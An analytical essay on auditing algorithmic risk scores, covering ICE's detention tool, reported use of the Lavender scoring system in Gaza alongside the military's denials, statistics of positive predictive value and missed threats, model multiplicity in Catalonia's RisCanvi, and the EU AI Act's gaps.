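Froude's claim that people cannot ignore an AI's output is too sweeping to settle by argument, but it can be tested by changing a tool's advice and seeing whether decisions change. ICE accidentally ran such a test in June 2017, when it edited the advice its detention tool gave. Officers made every final decision before and after the edit, so it should have had little effect if they were judging each case independently.

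*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after the edit. People arrested in late May and early June should be much alike, so a sudden change in decisions on the day of the edit was probably caused by it. The share of people released, including those released on bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. After the edit, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten and referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Officers disagreed with the tool only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they tried to release someone.

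By this estimate, about five people in every 100 stayed in detention because of a software edit. The other 95 would have had the same result under either version, which for most of them was detention. The tool therefore affected some outcomes despite human review, but it did not decide most cases.

Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release option from that of a change ICE made to its flight-risk scoring at the same time. Officers may also have read the removal as a message from their managers, and followed the managers more than the tool. These limits hardly matter for the OMB rule, because the software's output changed what happened to people either way.

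Simple override rates are harder to interpret because, as with OxRec, agreement need not mean deference. The pattern of disagreement is more informative. Hausman compares ICE officers with judges in two studies of criminal courts:

| Decision-makers | Rejected the lenient advice | Rejected the severe advice |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, release or detention (before June 2017) | Well over 50% | Almost never |
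| Judges, release or detention | 12% | Over 50% |
| Judges, diversion or no diversion | 57% | 27% |

In the first court study, when judges overrode the tool, it was mostly to release people. In the second, on diversion, they rejected lenient recommendations more often than severe ones, but still overrode more than a quarter of the severe ones. ICE officers hardly ever overrode severe recommendations. Hausman suggests that this may be because officers answer to supervisors, while judges are independent. Border Patrol agents also answer to supervisors, so they will probably respond to a flag more like ICE officers than like judges.

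The one-sidedness dates from the RCA's first weeks of national use. In February 2013 the tool recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of people, and supervisors ordered it for 76 per cent, according to Evans and Koulish. Supervisors also released 10 per cent, although the tool had recommended release for only 0.8 per cent. So reviewers were using their own judgement at that point, mostly to detain more people. Koulish and Evans cite a separate study, by Koulish and Ernesto Calvo, in which ICE officers overrode low-risk recommendations more often than high-risk ones. Human review protects people only if reviewers are at least as willing to correct a false alarm as a missed danger.

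More recent figures fit the same pattern. An inspector general's report from June 2024, summarised in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, found that ICE released 3 per cent of the people its tool recommended detaining. The Blaze's *ICE released over 11,000 'high flight risk' illegal aliens* gives the figures as 11,754 of 339,478 over two years. The inspector general treated these releases as a weakness in the process, but only 328 of those released had a high public safety rating, and nobody has shown that a high flight rating predicts absconding. The report also found that ICE had not completed the assessment at all for 33 per cent of detainees.

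OxRec's influence on Dutch probation staff suggests that immigration officers are not alone in deferring to scores. But a flag on a vehicle may influence events more than either OxRec or ICE's detention score. ICE officers and probation staff assess everyone who comes before them, whatever the score, while a Border Patrol agent considers only the vehicles that the algorithm picks out. The agent can decide not to stop a flagged car, but usually wouldn't have considered stopping it without the flag.

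Some agencies may also tell staff to trust a system's output over other evidence. Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, on Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that ICE officers use in the street. Thompson said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was "definitive" and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate showing US citizenship. This is one politician's account of a briefing. If it is accurate, the officer reviewing a match is allowed to ignore evidence that would reveal a mistake.

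Britain's Home Office has a comparable system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for officials to act on. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International in 2024 showed that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation, but not when they accepted one. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules to help staff prioritise work, and that an official reviews every recommendation. The RCA similarly required reasons only from supervisors who disagreed with it. This makes agreeing the quickest way for a busy official to get through a long list of cases.

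## Lavender and the scoring of suspected militants in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used threat scores from a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. The military denies that Lavender works this way.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets.

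### What the officers described

The officers said that in earlier wars the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that intelligence staff investigated each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. This made targets of tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

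By the officers' account, Lavender finds them as follows:

1. Staff give the software information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), another armed group.
2. The software learns which characteristics these people share.
3. It looks for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be a militant.
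4. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Lavender's inputs are not public. The closest thing to a public list is in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender. The book describes a similar, unnamed "target machine" and gives examples of incriminating features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

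A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not regard the ministry's employees as militants and thought such examples made the software more likely to mark civilians who communicate in similar ways.

For about the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. After that, the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Four of the six officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

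A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, checking only that the target was a man. The military assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if it marked a woman, because the armed wings have no women. Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill, but two of them said the limit in the early weeks was 15 or 20 for each junior militant. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

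B. defended the system, trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Statistical tools often predict better than unaided judgement, but nobody has published a direct comparison of Lavender with human analysts.

### The military's account

The Guardian saw the officers' accounts before publication. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the newspaper that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked.

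The IDF (2024) published a fuller description that June and last updated it in October 2026. According to the IDF, Lavender organises and connects information that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and the military regularly updates and verifies the data. A trained analyst must identify each target and cannot rely solely on the person's presence in the database. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing that strike's military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The rules forbid strikes on a whole category of people without individual assessments. The IDF says that its tools make analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes.

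Much of the military's account describes rules, while the officers described what they did, so both could be partly true. A rule may require an independent examination that officers under pressure complete in 20 seconds. The military could help settle the matter by publishing how long analysts spent on each person and how many people they rejected. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and analysts rejected almost nobody, their review missed most of Lavender's errors.

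The two accounts contradict each other on whether the military scores people at all, and on this point the evidence favours the officers. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the commander said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture may have been about an earlier system, but it shows that the unit had built one that ranks people in this way.

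### Later reporting and inquiries

A later report in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool with a percentage score. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel gives people in Gaza a "suspicion score" and routinely runs its AI systems at a confidence level as low as 80 per cent.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the Israeli military's digital tools, including Lavender, use faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks violating the laws of war. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

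*NAZA*, a documentary about the war, premiered in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. That is more than the original six, but it is not independent confirmation, because Abraham worked on both projects and had already published some of the film's testimony in earlier articles. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the military. In a longer rebuttal in October, it called the testimony uncorroborated and the witnesses junior (i24NEWS, *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts*, 2026). *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military again denied letting AI select targets.

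No official inquiry appears to have tested Lavender's accuracy. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites an April 2024 statement in which UN experts deplored Israel's use of "purported AI", but the statement was not a technical investigation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* reports that Israel's domestic security service asked the IDF in September 2026 whether it was investigating *NAZA*, but this question was about the film and not the system.

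Abraham reported, based on a classified Israeli database of militants' deaths, that at least 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed in the war were civilians. This is the best-known later figure, but it also does not measure Lavender's accuracy. If every strike killed one militant and five bystanders, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians even if Lavender had never marked the wrong person.

### What the 90 per cent figure leaves out

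The reported figure is a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people marked as militants who really are militants. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were wrongly included. It is unknown how many of them the military attacked.

What staff counted as correct matters more than the size of the sample they checked. If they checked 400 people and confirmed 360, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 87 to 93 per cent, or roughly 2,700 to 4,900 errors on the full list.

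Hamas has governed Gaza as well as fought Israel, so "affiliated with Hamas" can cover far more people than the members of its military wing. Suppose the 400 people included 300 members of the military wing, 60 police officers and other government employees, and 40 people with no link to Hamas. Lavender would be 90 per cent accurate if the checkers counted the government employees as affiliated, and 75 per cent accurate if they did not. Under the stricter definition, a list of 37,000 people would contain 9,250 errors. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who chose the training examples, the check could not have revealed the problem.

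The reported accuracy also depends on what evidence the checkers used. Lavender sometimes marked people because they were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A checker who looked at the same phone records might have confirmed the mistake. Suppose 120 of the 400 people were not militants, and the checkers spotted only 40 of those errors because they relied on the data behind the ratings. They would have reported 90 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 70 per cent. Abraham's sources do not say whether the checkers had separate evidence, whether they could see the ratings, or how they counted people they were unsure about.

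Even with a correct list of names, a strike could hit the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the military then bombed that person at home. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas would not catch this error, nor would checking that the person on the phone was male.

The check also could not show how many militants Lavender had missed, because the sample contained only people Lavender had selected. To estimate that number, staff would have had to investigate a random sample of the people it had not selected. If 5,700 of those 2.26 million people were militants, a sample of 400 would contain one on average, so staff would have needed a sample many times larger.

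The size of the list also casts doubt on the 90 per cent figure. If the figure held when the list was longest, at 37,000 names, 33,300 of those people were militants. According to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), US and Israeli estimates before the war put the membership of Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000. Even if Lavender had found all of them, the other 3,300 to 8,300 would have had to belong to PIJ. The estimates are rough, so this does not disprove the figure, but it suggests that Lavender was either remarkably good at finding militants or marking people under a broader definition.

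A PPV of 90 per cent would also require an exceptionally strong flag. With 30,000 militants among 2.3 million people, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 680. If Lavender was in effect choosing among 600,000 adult men, the ratio would still have to be 171, compared with 4.3 for the COMPAS flag for violence. A flag that strong is not impossible, since belonging to an armed group can leave direct traces in someone's communications, but the high ratio is a reason to ask for the details of the check.

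### Moving the threshold after the check

Suppose that Gaza had 30,000 militants and that staff checked the list at a threshold of 90. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Threshold | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | PPV | Share of militants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 32% |
| 90 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 60% |
| 85 | 37,000 | 24,800 | 12,200 | 67% | 83% |

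Lowering the threshold from 90 to 85 finds more militants, but it adds 17,000 people of whom only 40 per cent are militants. The new PPV is the average for the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

new PPV = (20,000 × 0.90 + 17,000 × 0.40) / 37,000 = 0.67

If the ratings rank people better than chance, the people just below the old threshold are less likely to be militants than those above it, so lowering the threshold reduces the PPV. Staff would need a new sample from the added group to measure the reduction, because the earlier check included nobody from that group.

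B. said that the number of people marked changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the military defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A broader definition is harder to detect than a lower threshold, because checkers who use the same definition will count the extra people as correct. ICE's edits to its detention tool similarly changed what a label meant without changing its name.

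The population also changed. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and many families had to leave their homes. If Lavender treated new phones and addresses as suspicious, as the 2021 book recommends, more civilians would have resembled militants as the war went on. A check from the war's second week would then have been out of date even if the threshold had stayed the same.

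Nor can anyone assume that a person with a rating of 80 has an 80 per cent chance of being a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a legal analysis of Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. The software receives confirmed militants as examples, but no confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, and some of them are militants whom nobody has identified. A model trained to separate the two groups estimates the chance that someone is already a known militant:

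P(known militant | data) = c × P(militant | data)

Here c is the share of militants Israel had already identified. This relationship holds only if the known militants were a random sample of all militants. They probably were not, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior ones. The ratings could therefore be least reliable for the people Lavender was supposed to find.

### Membership and danger

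As the officers describe it, Lavender scores whether a man currently belongs to Hamas's military wing, while the earlier tools in parole, bail and terrorism cases predict what someone will do. Researchers could therefore test Lavender's scores without waiting years or releasing anyone. They could compare the scores with captured membership or pay records that were not used to produce them. They would also need to check the dates of those records, because some people on an old list will have left the group.

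To test a score for future danger, researchers would have to follow people who remained free, which is impossible if the military kills everyone with a high score. If officials record a dead man as a militant because Lavender had marked him, that record will seem to confirm the rating.

By the IDF's account of the law, a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, so the military does not have to predict what that person will do. But people often describe membership scores as if they measured danger. In the 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre spoke of "dangerous people", and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Lavender as ranking people by how likely they are to pose a threat. B. was more careful about the distinction, saying that the police officers and civil defence workers on the list helped the Hamas government but "don't really endanger soldiers".

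A perfect membership score would give a rocket commander and a clerk in the same military wing the same high rating. It would give a low rating to a man with no group who was planning an attack alone. A check against membership records would count all three ratings as correct.

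## How an AI threat score can be audited

Intelligence officers reportedly checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked, which is one part of an audit. A full audit would also have examined the definition of a militant, the software, the threshold and the people Lavender had not marked. The order matters because an early mistake can make later results meaningless. For example, checking a score's calibration reveals little if the software calculates the score wrongly.

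| Step | Data needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the target outcome with the recorded proxy | An outside source on the target, such as victim surveys or hospital records | Design documents and staff instructions |
| 2. Check the code against the specification | Invented test cases | Source code, or at least a way to submit cases |
| 3. Test calibration by group and period | Dated scores, outcomes and group membership for each person | Individual records |
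| 4. Report PPV at the threshold in use | All flags, or a random sample, with the result of each investigation | Thresholds and case files |
| 5. Look for feedback | Outcomes that the score did not influence | Power to hide scores or randomise checks |
| 6. Log overrides and changes | Dated decisions, thresholds and definitions, with reasons | A log that starts on the first day of use |

### From the target to the log

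The auditor first asks the agency to write down the score's target outcome, population, follow-up period and proxy outcome. If no outside source records the target outcome, the auditor can still test the score against arrests, but the report should describe the results as predictions of arrest.

An auditor should also test what officials do with a score, because this may differ from its stated purpose. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DASH, a questionnaire that British police use in domestic abuse cases. Its developers wanted to structure a conversation between officer and victim. But the resulting risk grade determines who gets specialist help, so in practice it works as a prediction. One study found that officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance.

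An auditor can check the code by writing a second version of the scoring rule from the specification, running both versions on the same invented cases and investigating every difference. An agency can do this before launch, and it would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. A learned model has no such specification, because training produced its scoring rule. The auditor can still check that each input means the same thing in the live system as in the training data, which is where PATTERN went wrong.

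The auditor then tests calibration separately for each group and year, and has to allow for gaps that arise by chance. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, proposes a test that sorts people into ten bands and compares two groups within each. Suppose that in one band 750 of 1,000 white people do not reoffend, against 160 of 200 Black people, which is equivalent to 800 of 1,000. The band adds (800 − 750)² / 750, or 3.3, to a total across all ten bands, and a large total suggests a real difference. This calculation treats the 800 as exact, although it comes from only 200 people. Under a standard comparison of two proportions, which allows for the size of both groups, the five-point gap in this band could easily be chance.

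To calculate positive predictive value (PPV), the auditor needs the threshold that applied on each date and the result of every investigation, including those that found nothing. Investigators should not see the scores and should use evidence that the system did not use. If the agency detains everyone it flags, the auditor can report only a range for the share of them who would have offended.

Outsiders can run some of the feedback tests described for Chicago, but only the agency can hide scores from its officers or randomise patrols.

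Logging has to begin before the other steps in the table, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's reasons later. It is listed last because it continues for as long as the agency uses the score. The log should record officers' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with a flag, and each change to a threshold or definition.

### One hundred threats in a million people

Suppose a system scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are threats. It has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

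| | Threat | Not a threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 90, about twenty times that of the COMPAS flag for violence, but the PPV is still only 0.9 per cent, which means 111 false alarms for every correct flag.

An auditor can measure these false alarms well. If investigators check a random 1,000 of the flagged people and find nine threats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the PPV is about 0.4 to 1.7 per cent, so at least 98 per cent of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate is even easier to estimate. The system flags about 1 per cent of everyone, and nearly everyone is harmless, so the rate must be close to 1 per cent.

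Missed threats are harder to measure. Suppose investigators also check 10,000 randomly chosen people whom the system did not flag. With ten threats among the 989,911 unflagged people, they should expect to find 0.1, so they will probably find none. If p is the share of unflagged people who are threats, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. Finding none would therefore give an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of about 300 missed threats among all the unflagged people, which is three times the number of threats that exist.

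The agency doesn't know that there are 100 threats. If it investigated all 10,089 flagged people and found 90 threats, then found none in the random check, it could conclude only that the system catches between 23 and 100 per cent of threats.

Enlarging the sample lowers the upper limit on missed threats very slowly. To bring it down to 20, investigators would have to check about 138,000 unflagged people and find no threats among them. Even if only ten threats had been missed, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 78 per cent of the time, which would put the limit above 20.

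Investigators could instead check the 10,000 unflagged people with the highest scores. If they found six threats, they would know that the system had missed at least six. But they would learn nothing about dangerous people with very low scores, whom the system is worst at recognising.

All of this assumes that investigators can tell who is a threat. If "threat" means someone who will attack in the next five years, they can find signs that a person is planning an attack now, but not plans that the person will make next year. Investigating 10,000 people who aren't suspected of anything is also a serious intrusion.

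### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Many models can fit the same records about equally well and still label some people differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A person's label may then depend on which model the developer happened to pick.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured this with records from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a risk level, which staff and judges consider when making decisions about parole and prison conditions. The researchers studied 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and counted people as reoffenders if they went back to prison for a new offence within five years, which avoids using arrests as a proxy.

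Researchers trained simple points systems on data from people released earlier and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent reoffended. They found 78 such models with nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two of these models picked at random gave the same person the same label 91 per cent of the time. Nearly 70 per cent of the people got the same label from all 78.

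Singh and Castillo consider this disagreement limited, and they calculated how much greater it could have been. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about them. If each of the 78 models were wrong about 30 in 100 people, and those errors were spread as evenly as possible across people, two models picked at random would agree only about 57 per cent of the time. The actual models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people near the cut-off.

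The average of 91 per cent is reassuring for the prison service, but a prisoner has more reason to care that for just over 30 per cent of the people tested, more than 560, at least one model predicted reoffending while another, equally good model predicted the opposite. Other agencies cannot assume that their models agree as often. The 78 models were all of one type and met the same extra conditions, which Singh and Castillo suggest may have reduced the disagreement. Earlier studies found much more disagreement in the COMPAS data.

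Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that defendants should get the benefit of the doubt. Compared with the ordinary single models they trained, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 per cent but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. That trade-off is easier to accept for parole than for a system meant to stop mass killings, and a security agency might be tempted to use the highest score instead. With a million harmless people to score, that would add many false alarms.

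The study also shows why an audit must report error rates at the threshold in use. RisCanvi correctly classified 71.5 per cent of the people in the test, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 71 per cent. It missed 84 per cent of the reoffenders but flagged only 5 per cent of the others, so its likelihood ratio was 3.0, higher than the 1.9 of the ordinary single models. Part of the new models' apparent advantage may therefore come from a lower cut-off rather than a better ranking of people.

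To test for multiplicity, an auditor needs the training data as well as the finished model. The auditor can then train several equally accurate models and count how many flagged people lose their flag under at least one of them. Those people's flags depend on an arbitrary choice of model, which makes them a poor reason to detain anyone.

### Retraining and trade secrets

A validation result applies to one version of a model. Five-year outcomes for people released in 2019 were not complete until 2024, and an agency that retrained its model every month would have replaced it 60 times by then. The agency can at least test each new version on the latest group with complete outcomes, keep every old version, and record which version scored each person. It should also run the old and new versions on the same people, because two versions might each flag 10,000 people but agree on only 8,000 of them,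 and the totals would not show the difference.

Recent records can also skew the training data, because a person can be identified as a reoffender within months of release but as a non-reoffender only after five years. To include recent cases, Singh and Castillo added 1,958 reoffenders released between 2015 and 2018, but could not add any non-reoffenders from those years. This made reoffenders 55 per cent of the training data, compared with 29 per cent of the test data. Scores from a model trained this way need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

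Secrecy can prevent an audit. Kent and colleagues found that many police tools are proprietary and that developers rarely publish their validation reports, if they have any. They add that police may have a legitimate reason to hide the exact criteria, because people could use them to game the score, but an agency can show the criteria to an auditor in confidence and publish the error rates.

An auditor who can only submit cases and read the scores can measure calibration and positive predictive value. To find out why a score fails, the auditor also needs the code and the training data, so an agency should secure access to both in the purchase contract.

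A vendor's own figures are a weak substitute for outside testing. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A similar failure at a border agency could last much longer, because the agency may never learn whether a traveller was dangerous, whereas a hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis.

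Even an agency with full access may have no staff who can make use of that access. Kent and colleagues report that police forces often have few or no staff with the skills to monitor a model, notice when it stops working or retrain it properly.

### Language models as risk scorers

An official can also paste a case file into a general language model and ask for the probability that the person will commit an attack. Liu and colleagues apply their argument about prediction and intervention to language models too, but auditing a language model takes extra steps.

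The instrument to be audited is the model together with the way the agency runs it. The model's answer can change with the wording of the request, the order of the documents and the version the vendor is running at the time, and some models give different answers to an identical request. An auditor therefore has to fix the version, the wording and the settings, and then run each file several times. If the same man gets 10 per cent on one run and 40 per cent on the next, the auditor can tell that the score is unreliable without checking any outcomes.

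Old cases make a poor test because a language model's training data may include news reports of the trial or attack, so the model could reproduce the reported outcome instead of predicting it. Removing names may not prevent this if the details are distinctive. A fair test uses only cases whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended.

The percentage a model states may also not match any observed rate. In 2024 Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested 17 language models on facts about people in US census data, such as income. The models' estimates contained much useful information, but most were badly calibrated. Models trained to follow instructions were overconfident, and the others were underconfident. Newer models may do better, but an agency would still have to measure calibration for its own model, request and population, and dangerousness is much harder to check than income.

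Rare threats make that measurement very hard. Even a 1 per cent risk can be far too high for a harmless-looking traveller. If a model gave that score to all of the million people in the earlier example, it would predict 10,000 threats where there are 100. An auditor can correct the average if the true total is known, but for most threats nobody knows it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which categorizes systems by risk, makes some of these checks a legal duty but leaves large gaps. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

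Other systems that police use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending count as high-risk. So do systems that border and immigration authorities use to judge whether someone entering the EU poses a security risk or is likely to migrate irregularly. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, document the design, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and state how accurate the system is. Developers must also reduce the risk that feedback loops reinforce bias, as Singh and Castillo note.

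These duties match several steps of the audit, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum PPV. Technical standards should supply such details. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

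Outside scrutiny is also limited. For most police and border systems, developers are allowed to assess their own compliance. Authorities must register these systems in a non-public section of an EU database, so a traveller cannot look up which system flagged them.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of Lavender would be exempt, and so would a score used only by an intelligence service. If the police used the same score to investigate crime, the Act would apply to that use. The agencies that try to predict the rarest outcomes and hold the most secret data can therefore have the fewest duties to test their scores.

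The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk police and border systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling |
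| 2 August 2026 | National market surveillance authorities get their enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for police, migration and border systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in the EU's large shared databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 |

Enforcement may begin later than the table suggests because it depends on each member state having set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026). The last date in the table comes from the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That date matters for border scoring because the shared databases include ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, which compares visa-free travellers' applications with risk indicators. If those indicators rely on AI and are in use by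 August 2027, they do not have to comply until more than three years later.

To test calibration by ethnicity, a developer has to process data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a new amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should make audits easier.

### Auditing or prohibition

Amnesty International thinks no audit can make such systems acceptable. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which draws on 133 academic publications, calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover simple points systems as well as machine learning, even where a human makes the final decision. It would also cover predictions of reoffending, and therefore most of the tools that courts and parole boards use.

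Amnesty objects that random sampling in a statistical audit corrects for whom officials choose to investigate, but not for the social conditions and official practices that shape what they record. A statistical link between a characteristic and an offence also does not establish cause. Amnesty argues that statistics can raise a suspicion of discrimination but cannot prove its absence. Human review does not solve this, because the system has already singled the person out by the time an official looks at the case.

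DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, profiled students to find misuse. The organisation Algorithm Audit tested the three criteria in the profile. It found no statistical support for using a student's age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home helped predict misuse, but it was closely linked to migration background, and the auditors judged it inappropriate as well. Amnesty objected that the criteria should have been rejected without any statistics, because DUO had never documented why it chose them. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk.

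Amnesty is right that the missing documents were a sufficient reason to stop. But the audit gave grounds for rejecting all three criteria, so the case hardly shows that auditing protects bad profiles. The stronger complaint is that the audit came after DUO had used the profile to investigate students.

Two Dutch cities show why it matters when a model is tested. Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to choose about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation between 2017 and 2021, although its own evaluation found the model only marginally better than random selection. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fairer model, tested it for bias and ran a pilot. The city dropped the project when the pilot showed continuing bias and no improvement on human caseworkers. Amnesty treats the Amsterdam case as proof that technical fixes fail. The case also shows that testing before full use can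 stop a flawed model, although the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros by then.

Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) says the data needed to predict individual crime or fraud well enough "does not and will never exist", which would settle the dispute if true. For rare threats, the example of a million people supports something close to this, because even an honest agency could not count the threats it missed. The claim goes too far for crime in general, because researchers can follow thousands of released prisoners, and tools such as Static-99R rank them better than chance. Whether those rankings are good enough depends on the decision they are used for.

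Kent and colleagues, by contrast, argue that police and courts cannot avoid assessing risk, so the alternative to a tool is unaided judgement, which is usually less accurate and much harder to inspect. They conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. Some of them, including Fazel, develop such tools, but they chose as case studies only tools in which none of them had an interest.

The argument against banning scores is strongest where an official must make a decision about everyone. A parole board must decide whether to release each prisoner, and without a score it has to rely on its own prediction. Amnesty wants states to investigate welfare fraud only when they have concrete evidence against an individual, but no such evidence exists for a crime that a prisoner has not yet committed. The argument is much weaker for travellers and drivers. A border agency does not have to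 judge how dangerous each of a million people is, and without the score most of them would attract no attention.

Amnesty's alternative is to choose whom to check at random, which treats everyone alike. It would also give auditors the data they lack, on people who were checked without regard to their score. But random checks would find far fewer threats. In the earlier example, officials who checked 10,089 people at random would find about one threat, where the score finds 90. An agency will focus on the score being 90 times better than chance, and Amnesty on the 9,999 innocent people it puts under suspicion. Both figures are correct, and which should weigh more depends on what happens to a flagged person, because a month in detention would harm those 9,999 people far more than a second look at their passports.

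Liberty, the British civil liberties group, takes a position between the two in its campaign *Demand Limits on Police AI*. It calls for compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. The agency would bear the burden of proof, as it did in Amsterdam but not in Rotterdam. Liberty does not say what should happen to a system that auditors can test only in part. A score for rare threats might pass every check on its code, its calibration between groups and its false alarms, yet the agency still could not say how many dangerous people the score had missed.
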